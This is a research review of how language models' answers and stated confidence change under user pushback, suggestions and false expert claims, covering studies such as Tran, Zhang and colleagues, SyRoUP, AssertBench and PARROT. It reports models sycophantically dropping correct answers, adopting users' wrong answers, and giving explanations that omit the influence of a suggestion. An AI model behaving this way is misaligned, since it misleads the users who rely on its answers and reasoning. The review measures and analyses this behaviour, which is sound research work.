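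The signed scores therefore measure departures from the information in the prompt, not from the true share of correct answers. A model might reasonably discount that information, especially a claim of 100% accuracy. But discounting it would weaken the model's response to the advice, so it can't explain why the models responded too strongly when their first answers were hidden.

A second difficulty is that a model's probabilities may be inconsistent with one another even without social pressure. In BASIL's abstract condition, Bayesian error already ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, far more than most changes caused by the user's opinion. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in seven models. The models estimated a patient's chance of diabetes from some medical measurements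 and then received the rest. The typical gap between the stated and calculated probabilities was about 24 points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least.

For every model except GPT-4o, the probability the model stated after the extra measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one it stated before them. The calculated probability also predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one. In these cases, the error was clearly in the model's final estimate. Without known outcomes, a mismatch shows only that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, and the error may be in the model's estimate of how likely the evidence was.

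*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a model with Bayes' rule. It checks, for instance, whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 and whether a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' changes in confidence correlated better with the changes Bayes' rule requires. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that always changed its log odds by 2.58 times the correct amount would still have a perfect correlation.

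How researchers measure confidence can also change the conclusion. Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones, scoring the tendency from −1 to +1. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when confidence came from token probabilities and +0.64 when it came from repeated sampling. BASIL relies on verbalized confidence. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that such confidence may reflect commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

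A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Atwell and colleagues note that their test does not require a calibrated model, since it measures only how the model's probabilities change. Suppose a model starts at 0.80 on answers that are right 60% of the time. If it uses the true rates at which users object to right and wrong answers in the worked case, it will move to 0.40 after an objection. That update follows Bayes' rule, but only 20% of the disputed answers are right. A model can also start with a calibrated 0.80 and use the wrong objection rates. If it uses 30% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones, it will move consistently to 0.75, when the correct value is 0.40. Finding either error requires graded answers, which the accuracy-based studies of pushback provide.

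## Experiments that score calibration after user pushback

If researchers grade the model's answer after every user message, they can compare its confidence directly with its accuracy rather than with a Bayesian ideal. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this for three small open models and found that calibration usually got worse after an objection. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared four confidence readings on the same conversations. After one user message, calibration error fell for one reading, rose for two and barely changed for the fourth.

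### Calibration error at each turn

Zhang, Li and colleagues define ECE@T as the ECE of the answers at turn $T$ of a conversation. ECE@D is the ECE of the whole dataset, with answers from all turns in the same bins. ECE@T is thus a per-context score, with each turn as a context, and ECE@D is the pooled score, in which calibration errors at different turns can cancel.

The experiment ran as follows:

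1. The model answers a short factual question in a brief phrase.
2. A script replies with one of eight critical messages, chosen at random, whether the answer is right or wrong.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers record its new answer and confidence.
4. The script continues until the model changes its answer or the conversation reaches five turns.

The eight pushback messages range from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only one proposes a different answer. GPT-3.5 graded the answers. ECE@2 compares the model's confidence in its second answer with whether that answer is right, so a model can change its answer and stay calibrated as long as its confidence changes with its accuracy.

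The table gives the results for TriviaQA. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

| Model and reading | ECE@1 | ECE@2 | ECE@D (all turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sequence likelihood | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized | 0.220 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 0.229 | 0.325 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistency | 0.198 | 0.281 | 0.255 |
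| Qwen 2.5 7B, sequence likelihood | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.223 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, verbalized | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.394 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, P(True) | 0.314 | 0.383 | 0.273 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, self-consistency | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sequence likelihood | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 9B, verbalized | 0.264 | 0.309 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 2 9B, P(True) | 0.257 | 0.274 | 0.176 |
| Gemma 2 9B, self-consistency | 0.307 | 0.362 | 0.468 |

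After the user's first objection, the error for Llama's sequence likelihood quadrupled to 26 points, and the model became overconfident. Someone who saw only the pooled score of 0.094 would expect an error of about 9 points. Across the three datasets, ECE rose from the first turn to the second in 33 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and reading, and it fell by at most 3 points in the other three. The average rise was about 10 points for Llama and Qwen and 3 for Gemma.

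In five of the twelve rows, the pooled score is lower than the score for each of the first two turns. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled, but the pooled score also includes turns three to five, which may have had smaller errors. For Gemma's self-consistency, the pooled error of 0.468 is higher than the error at either of the first two turns. Pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the per-turn scores, so the error in the later turns must have been higher on average than 0.468.

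The stopping rule may explain this. A conversation reaches turn three only if the model has kept its answer, and an answer kept after an objection is likely to recur in repeated samples whether or not it is right. Differences between ECE@1 and ECE@5 therefore partly reflect which answers remain in the later turns. Comparing the first two turns avoids this problem because every conversation has both.

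### Confidence that rises as answers go wrong

Zhang, Li and colleagues looked more closely at Llama's sequence likelihood. Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The answer had changed from right to wrong in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose after the objection.

This figure shows that an application can't treat a rise in likelihood as confirmation that the model was right to change its answer. Whether rising confidence is a warning sign depends on the share of all conversations that went from right to wrong, which we can't get from this figure. If that share were also 24%, a rise in confidence would carry no information about such changes, and if it were 40%, a rise would be mildly reassuring.

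The researchers found a possible source of the extra confidence by recomputing the likelihood of each answer from later turns as if it had directly followed the original question.

| ECE@2 on TriviaQA, sequence likelihood | With the conversation | Without the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.081 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.334 | 0.247 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.155 | 0.103 |

Without the conversation, Llama's error was nearly as low as on first answers. The preceding text seems to inflate the likelihood, probably because an answer is easier to predict once it has appeared in the conversation. This is a flaw in using likelihood to measure confidence, and the model may not have become more certain in any other sense. Removing the conversation suits this experiment because the scripted objections follow right and wrong answers alike. With real users, it would also discard any evidence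 in their objections.

For this closer analysis, the researchers reported the best calibration results from five random seeds, so the typical error may be larger. They also trained a probe called MTCal to reduce the error at each turn.

A model may also change an answer that it first gave with high confidence. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% after the researchers added interfering context. Because every answer was correct at the start, accuracy could not rise. The result therefore measures how often interference made correct answers wrong, not its net effect on a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

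### Objections and proposed answers

Users can push back by only objecting ("I think that's wrong") or by suggesting an answer the model could adopt ("I think it's Paris"). Tran separates the act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from the answer the user supplies, which may be right, wrong or absent. In the main experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of them correctly. Each conversation then continued in several versions that differed only in the user's next message.

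| User's message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Objects, no alternative | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

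Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because the user supplies another one, not because the user objects. The evidence is strong for corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right. In every full-size pairing of model and dataset that Tran kept, an objection that included the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. The result also held across 27 everyday rewordings. "I think it's" followed by the right answer turned about 30% of all answers from wrong to right, while "I think you might be off" did so for about 5%.

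This conclusion is too simple for cases where the model lost a right answer. The model lost 60% of its right answers after an objection that offered no alternative, twice as many as after an objection that named a wrong answer. An objection alone leads the model to change its answer without pointing it to a better one. Seven of the eight messages used by Zhang, Li and colleagues object without offering an alternative, which helps to explain why right answers so often became wrong in their experiment.

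Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a related effect while auditing SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy. SycEval compares objections that come before the model's answer with objections that come after it. In its two weaker forms of objection, only the earlier objection names an answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer. In three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. Part of this increase is inevitable, since a model can match an unnamed answer only by chance. When both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests. Gupta and colleagues measured only whether answers changed, not confidence.

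Errors that survived one request to answer again were hard to correct without new information. Tran's main experiment had 81 such errors. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model was allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right, so abstaining was only weak evidence of a mistake.

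In four models, a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the right answer and 2% to 12% if it did not. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had previously answered correctly.

### Four readings of the same conversation

Tran recorded verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a probe's prediction of correctness for the same answers. Tran trained the probe on first answers and then kept it fixed. The table shows the average change from the first answer to the second for Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA.

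| User's message | Accuracy | Verbalized | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Verbalized confidence fell by similar amounts whether the user's message lowered accuracy by 15 points or raised it by 25. Likelihood rose even when the user only asked again, in line with the inflation Zhang, Li and colleagues found in their experiment. On average, P(True) changed little except when the user proposed a wrong answer.

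An average change can still hide movements in both directions. After the user supplied the right answer, P(True) rose by 0.15 on corrected answers and fell by 0.41 on answers graded as newly wrong, for an average near zero. Most of the answers graded as newly wrong were grading errors in which the first answer was an acceptable variant. After persuasion towards a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on the answers that went from right to wrong. Since P(True) can't exceed 1, it averaged at most about 0.15 afterwards. Qwen gave the user's wrong answer but, when asked separately, rated it unlikely to be true.

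For that last kind of message, Tran also computed ECE and AUROC on the 195 questions with a usable verbalized confidence at both turns.

| Reading | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

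From the same 195 conversations, a tester who measured only verbalized confidence would report that persuasion improved calibration, one who measured only likelihood would report that it nearly doubled the calibration error, and one who measured only P(True) would report almost no effect.

### Why the lower verbalized error is not an improvement

After the persuasive message, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44 and its mean verbalized confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10. Its underconfidence therefore grew slightly on average, from 31 to 34 points, even though ECE fell.

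We can work out what changed from these averages. Let $O$ be the part of ECE from bins where confidence is above accuracy, and $U$ the part from bins where confidence is below accuracy. Their sum is the ECE, and $U - O$ is the overall underconfidence.

| | $U + O$ (ECE) | $U - O$ | $U$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.497 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| After | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Most of the fall in ECE came from the overconfident bins, which nearly disappeared as Qwen lowered its stated confidence almost everywhere. The rest came from the underconfident bins, where lower accuracy reduces the calibration error. A model that always stated a confidence of zero would have an ECE equal to its accuracy, so the same loss of accuracy would cut its ECE from 0.59 to 0.44. That drop is larger than Qwen's, but it would come entirely from getting more answers wrong.

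After pushback, the AUROC of verbalized confidence rose from 0.564, close to chance, to 0.729, so it became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a stated confidence of 0.10 is still too low when 44% of the answers are right. Verbalized confidence also ranked answers less well than P(True) at both turns. Likelihood got worse on both measures, with ECE rising by 18 points and AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.630.

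### Results that hold for one model only

The ECE comparison used one kind of message, one model and one dataset. Other parts of Tran's study cover more models, and several results did not hold across them.

- **Falling verbalized confidence:** it fell after all four main messages in all six Qwen 2.5 7B datasets, but in no other model with usable values. In Phi-4 it moved in the opposite direction for all four. Qwen 2.5 3B and 14B, from the same family, became slightly more confident after the user agreed.
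- **A probe that follows the retained answer:** in Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's confidence rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran infers that the probe follows whichever answer the model keeps, not whether the answer is true. On questions that the probe had not seen in training, the rise on persistent errors held up for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with cleaned answers, for Llama 3 8B. It did not hold up for the other four models.
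- **The exact pattern of the four readings:** this belongs to Qwen 2.5 7B. Four other models also had readings that disagreed, but in different ways. Likelihood still rose after a repeated request in three of them, and P(True) moved by less than 0.03.

Most of these analyses were exploratory. Before generating any data, Tran predicted that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's confidence would not, but verbalized confidence fell by 0.17. Tran also predicted that the probe would forecast correctness after persuasion better than verbalized confidence would. Its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Tran found the disagreement between readings after both predictions had failed, so it needs a new test designed for it. Only the later experiments on persistent errors and retrieved sentences followed plans fixed in advance.

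### Two opposite results for Qwen

Both groups tested Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA and measured verbalized confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the model's ECE rose by about 15 points after pushback, while Tran found that it fell by about 12.

| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | One of eight, only one of which names an answer | A challenge that always names a wrong answer |
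| Test questions | 1,000 | 195 |
| Choice of tokens | Random sampling at temperature 0.7 | Always the most probable token |
| Grading | GPT-3.5 | Text matching |
| Verbalized ECE | 0.436 to 0.582 | 0.497 to 0.375 |
| Likelihood ECE | 0.241 to 0.334 | 0.230 to 0.411 |
| P(True) ECE | 0.314 to 0.383 | 0.220 to 0.203 |

The likelihood results agree well. They start at almost the same value, and both rise. Differences in questions or grading would affect all the readings, so they are unlikely to explain why only some disagree.

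A more likely explanation is that the model was overconfident in one experiment and underconfident in the other, since a loss of accuracy can raise ECE in the first case and lower it in the second. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.59 to 0.44, as it did for Tran. ECE rises from 0.31 to 0.46 if the model always states a confidence of 0.90, but falls from 0.49 to 0.34 if it always states 0.10.

Tran's version of Qwen was clearly underconfident. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not give the direction of the verbalized error. But confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE higher than the model's accuracy. If accuracy after their messages was also near 0.44, at least 0.14 of the 0.582 ECE must have come from overconfidence.

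In a guessing-game experiment by a separate group at Cambridge and Fudan universities, Qwen 2.5 7B stated an average confidence of 0.86 partway through games in which it was right only about a quarter of the time. Tran's average of 0.28 on much easier questions is therefore unusual. Tran's prompts asked for confidence in a separate field alongside the answer, which may have caused the difference.

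Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the pushback to the question, one small Qwen model abandoned right answers 19 points more often, and another 8 points less often. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked for brief answers in an instruction before the conversation, while Tran asked for them in some of the follow-up messages.

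Settling this would require running both sets of messages and both confidence prompts on the same questions and reporting signed error. Until then, the two results support only the conclusion that Qwen's verbalized confidence did not follow the change in its accuracy. They do not establish whether pushback generally raises or lowers Qwen's ECE.

### Confidence as clues accumulate

Confidence should also change when a user adds information without disputing anything. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games and quiz questions that reveal one clue at a time. In one game, the model has to name a city and is told first that it is in Asia, then that it is inland, then that its climate is tropical. The model guesses after every clue, so each turn has an answer to grade.

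The conversations vary in length, so the researchers measure progress as the share of clues revealed so far. They divide this scale into $B$ levels and compute

$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the average accuracy and confidence at level $b$. Despite its name, InfoECE has no confidence bins. Overconfident and underconfident answers at the same level can cancel, so it is closer to a signed error per context than to ECE@T. A model that gave every guess at a given level the same confidence, equal to its accuracy there, would score a perfect zero.

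They also introduced P(Sufficient), the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the clues are enough to conclude that its guess is correct. The table shows InfoECE for the city game.

| Model | Verbalized | Self-consistency | P(True) | P(Sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.381 | 0.671 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.655 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.053 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.266 |
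| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.576 | 0.283 |

The models named the right city only 13% to 19% of the time, so the large calibration errors are mostly overconfidence. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. P(Sufficient) did best in this game, but for Qwen 2.5 72B in a game about everyday objects, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 0.459, worse than the 0.421 for P(True).

P(Sufficient) also estimates whether the clues are enough to determine the answer, whereas calibration concerns how likely the answer is to be right. If four cities fit the clues equally well, a guess has a 25% chance of being right, but the clues are not sufficient, so the ideal P(Sufficient) is near zero. Its low error in the city game may partly reflect low accuracy, since any estimate that stays low will have low error when most answers are wrong.

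Zhang, Yang and colleagues also wanted confidence to rise steadily as clues accumulate, which they measured with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give five rising pairs and one falling pair, for a tau of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, tau was 0.82 for P(Sufficient) and 0.03 for P(True).

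A perfect tau is not always desirable. If a model guesses a coastal city and is then told that the city is inland, its next guess may warrant less confidence than its first. More information should raise a well-calibrated model's confidence on average, but not at every step.

### Turns that add no information

To test whether confidence depends on the content of the clues or just the number of turns, the researchers replaced some clues with empty ones, such as the fact that the city has roads. An empty clue should leave confidence unchanged, but P(True) rose from 0.74 to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.52 to 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The other two models showed no significant rise in this game.

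P(Sufficient) often fell instead, from 0.41 to 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.14 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that P(Sufficient) tracks information and not length. But an empty clue, such as "the city has roads", does not make the earlier clues any less sufficient, so by the Bayesian standard a fall is as much an error as a rise.

The format of a conversation can also change a model's confidence when the facts and the accuracy stay about the same. When the researchers condensed the clues in the objects game into a short summary in a single prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's average P(Sufficient) dropped from 0.35 to 0.15, while its accuracy was 32%, compared with 34% before.

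The apparent source of an answer has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models were more confident in an answer when it was shown as their own instead of the user's, by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". ECE also rose, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The models rated all four options for each exam question, including the three wrong ones, so a general rise in confidence was bound to increase the error of models that were already overconfident. The effect on ECE could be smaller in ordinary use, where models rate only the answer they chose.

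### Elaboration and drift

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence drifts as it builds on its own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions and then received four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in separate conversations.

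Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average over the five turns. The drop came almost entirely from five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's confidence hardly moved. On factual questions, none of the three models' confidence changed.

The calibration results are much less trustworthy. Claude's ECE over the five turns was 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076 and 0.320, and GPT-5.2's also rose and fell. In the control condition, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. Each attempt was a fresh conversation that included nothing from earlier ones, so their order can't matter, and a drop of this size points to a fault in the scoring. Harshavardhan instead interprets the drop as natural improvement that elaboration prevents.

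The open-ended questions are a likely source, since they have no single correct answer to check confidence against. With only 15 questions, changing the grade of one answer also shifts accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. The study weakly suggests that Claude becomes less confident when it elaborates on matters of opinion, but it provides no usable evidence about calibration.

### What small open models can show

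Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial models. A major advantage of small open models is that researchers can read their token probabilities and activations. Tran needed that access to compare four readings of the same answer, and Zhang, Li and colleagues needed it to recompute likelihood with the conversation removed. Small models also take little enough compute that researchers can test many versions of a message while keeping everything else fixed.

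These experiments prove that certain failures can happen. One model whose calibration error rises from 0.06 to 0.26 after an objection, while its pooled error is 0.09, is enough to show that a good pooled score doesn't guarantee calibration after pushback. One set of conversations in which ECE rises for likelihood and falls for verbalized confidence is enough to show that results for the two confidence measures are not interchangeable.

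These experiments don't show how large the effects are in other models, or even which way they go. Small models differ widely. When a user objected and named a wrong answer, Llama 3 8B lost 56 right answers on 200 TriviaQA questions and Phi-4 lost only 8. Phi-4 did change its answers when the user supplied the right one, correcting 50 errors and losing no right answers. Size alone does not explain such differences, since Llama 3 8B lost more right answers than Qwen 2.5 3B, which is less than half its size.

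The tasks were narrow as well. Tran and Zhang, Li and colleagues asked for answers of a few words and used scripted users. Tran set aside most results for Qwen3, a model that reasons before answering, because the length limit cut off its reasoning. We can therefore learn little from their results about models that reason at length before they reply.

Developers have published little about calibration after user pushback. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) examined the technical reports for every major frontier model since GPT-4 and found none that measured whether confidence matches correctness, even for single questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested verbalized confidence in frontier models with 200 multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, although newer models were not always better calibrated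 than older ones. The benchmark did not include multi-turn conversations, so it can't show whether the improvement persists after a user objects.

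## Experiments on user suggestions, praise and assigned personas

A user can influence a model's answer by suggesting one first. For example, a message such as "I think it's Paris, but what do you think?" can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it. As with objections, how confident the model should be depends on how often users who make such suggestions are right.

### Suggestions from users who are right or wrong

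Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, simulated users whose suggestions ranged from always wrong to always right. In the main task, four open models read the start of a conversation and predicted how it would end, such as whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. A second task used 3,900 exam and reasoning questions. The models received each question without a suggestion, with a right one and with a wrong one. Sometimes the user also claimed to be 20% or 80% sure.

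In the conversation task, wrong suggestions lowered average accuracy from 56% to 20%, and right ones raised it to 86%. How sure the user sounded mattered much less. Wrong suggestions lowered Qwen2 72B's accuracy by 20 points when the user was 80% sure and by 17 points when the user was 20% sure. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 42 points in both cases. The models' reasoning rarely showed this influence. Of the Qwen2 explanations that the researchers checked, half followed a wrong suggestion, but only 1.5% mentioned one.

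To find out whether confidence could warn the user instead, Sicilia and colleagues took a raw reading $Z$, either verbalized or based on token probabilities. They converted it into a probability $P$ of being correct with Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to graded answers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha Z + \beta$$

Their measure, Brier Score Bias, is the Brier score without suggestions minus the Brier score with them. A positive value means the score improved when users made suggestions. In the conversation task, Brier Score Bias was positive for every reading and every level of user accuracy. The researchers concluded that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

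### A better Brier score without better confidence

The improvement was largest when suggestions were always wrong or always right. According to an appendix to the paper, this is because outcomes vary less when a model gets nearly everything wrong or nearly everything right, which lowers the Brier score.

The table shows how much of the improvement comes from this effect alone. The likelihood scores are the published results for the conversation task. The constant scores are calculated here from the published accuracies by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy with and without suggestions.

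| Suggestions that are right | Accuracy with suggestion | Likelihood, without → with suggestion | Constant, without → with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.286 → 0.186 | 0.278 → 0.194 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.262 → 0.238 | 0.256 → 0.242 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.256 → 0.219 | 0.251 → 0.215 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.276 → 0.142 | 0.268 → 0.140 |

The constant is the same whatever the question, answer or suggestion, yet its score improves almost as much. The models' improvement is therefore not evidence that they adjusted their confidence to account for the suggestions.

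The results on the second task support this explanation. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on that task from 57% to 43%, but the variation in outcomes was almost unchanged, and the Brier score stayed at 0.234.

The scores without a suggestion come from the same prompts and answers in every row, but they differ because the researchers fitted one Platt curve to prompts with and without suggestions. When all suggestions are wrong, overall accuracy is 38%. A constant confidence of 0.38 is calibrated on the mix, but it is 18 points too low without a suggestion and 18 points too high with one. The likelihood scores are close to the constant's, so the fitted confidences probably had similar errors. Without a suggestion, their Brier score is 0.286, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

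### A separate curve for each kind of suggestion

SyRoUP, the correction that Sicilia and colleagues propose, adds two terms to Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha Z + \beta + \gamma_{k} + \delta_{k} Z$$

Here $k$ is the kind of prompt: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated certainty, one from a user who is 20% sure, or one from a user who is 80% sure. Each kind has its own $\gamma$ and $\delta$, so in effect it has its own Platt curve. In the example above, SyRoUP could replace 0.38 with 0.56 for prompts without a suggestion and 0.20 for prompts with one.

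The researchers report the Brier skill score, which is the share of the variation in correctness that the confidences explain. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy, scores zero. The table shows results for token probabilities. "Calibrated users" are right 20% of the time when they say they are 20% sure and 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

| Task and users | Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
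|---|---|---|
| Conversations, calibrated users | −0.6% | 5.0% |
| Conversations, users right half the time | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| Questions, suggestions always wrong | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Questions, suggestions 75% right | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Questions, suggestions always right | 2.0% | 13.1% |

SyRoUP helps when the kind of prompt predicts accuracy. If users are right half the time no matter how sure they sound, accuracy with a suggestion averages about 53%, close to the 56% without one, so separate curves add almost nothing. SyRoUP also has no term for whether the model's answer matches the suggestion, although a match makes the answer more likely to be correct when users are usually right. Curves fitted to well-informed users will give overconfident estimates for less informed ones.

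### True statements that the user calls false

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) presented each of 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset in three ways. The user claimed to know the statement was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or admitted not knowing. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed or disagreed and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

For every model, calibration error was lowest when the user called the statement correct and highest when the user called it incorrect. The difference was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini. (The benchmark uses a root mean square version of ECE, which gives large gaps more weight.)

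Lee and Chowdhary conclude that disagreement with the user destabilizes a model's assessment of its own confidence. The same result could arise even if the model's confidence never changed. Suppose a model always agrees with the user and always states 90% confidence. Because every statement is true, the model has 100% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10 when the user calls the statement correct, but 0% accuracy and an error of 0.90 when the user calls it incorrect. Adding an equal number of false statements would bring accuracy to 50% and the error to 0.40 in both cases, so the difference would disappear.

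AssertBench shows that these models' confidence did not follow their accuracy when users rejected true statements. For o3-mini, confidence in the neutral version also gave some indication of which answers would change. It averaged about 89% on statements where the model held its position and 71% where it did not. GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern, averaging 71% where it held its position and 76% where it did not.

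### False claims from an expert

Users often present a suggestion as expert knowledge. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from MMLU twice, adding a false claim from a supposed expert the second time. On medical questions, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician who was confident in a wrong option. When a provider made token probabilities available, the researchers measured the model's confidence in the right option and in the expert's wrong one.

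| Model | Accuracy, before → after claim | Chose expert's option | Switched to expert's option | Confidence in right option | Confidence in expert's option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% → 4% | 94% | 76% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% → 18% | 80% | 71% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% → 50% | 44% | 38% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 71% | 16% | 8% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 76% | 10% | 4% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
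| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 91% → 88% | 8% | 5% | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The benchmark's main figure is the share of answers that match the expert's option, which overstates the expert's influence because some models had already chosen that option. GPT-5 gave 47 matching answers, but it had given 35 of them before the expert's claim. The claim changed GPT-5's answer to the wrong option on only 12 of 1,302 questions.

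GPT-4 had an average confidence of 0.95 in the false answers it adopted, compared with 0.87 in its correct answers. Its average confidence after the claim would have exceeded its accuracy by about 58 points even if its confidence in every other answer had been zero. By contrast, GPT-4.1's accuracy and average confidence in each option barely changed.

Çelebi and colleagues also report calibration errors for separate types of outcome, but these can't be ordinary ECE. On questions where GPT-4 was wrong both times and ended up with the expert's option, the reported error is as low as 0.002. Ordinary ECE equals the average confidence when every answer in a group is wrong, and that average would be far higher here.

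Multiple-choice questions may overstate how well models resist false claims. On 100 difficult science questions without answer options, GPT-4.1 adopted the false claim in 27% of cases and GPT-5 in 14%. These questions were also harder, so the format may not fully explain these rates.

### Questions and assertions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models respond differently when a user asserts an idea instead of asking about it. AISI took yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe") or a conviction ("I am convinced"). Two language models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

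Models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in response to assertions. Scores rose from statements to beliefs to convictions, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The latter result is in line with BASIL's finding that a user's belief influences models more than a stranger's. Rewording an assertion as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

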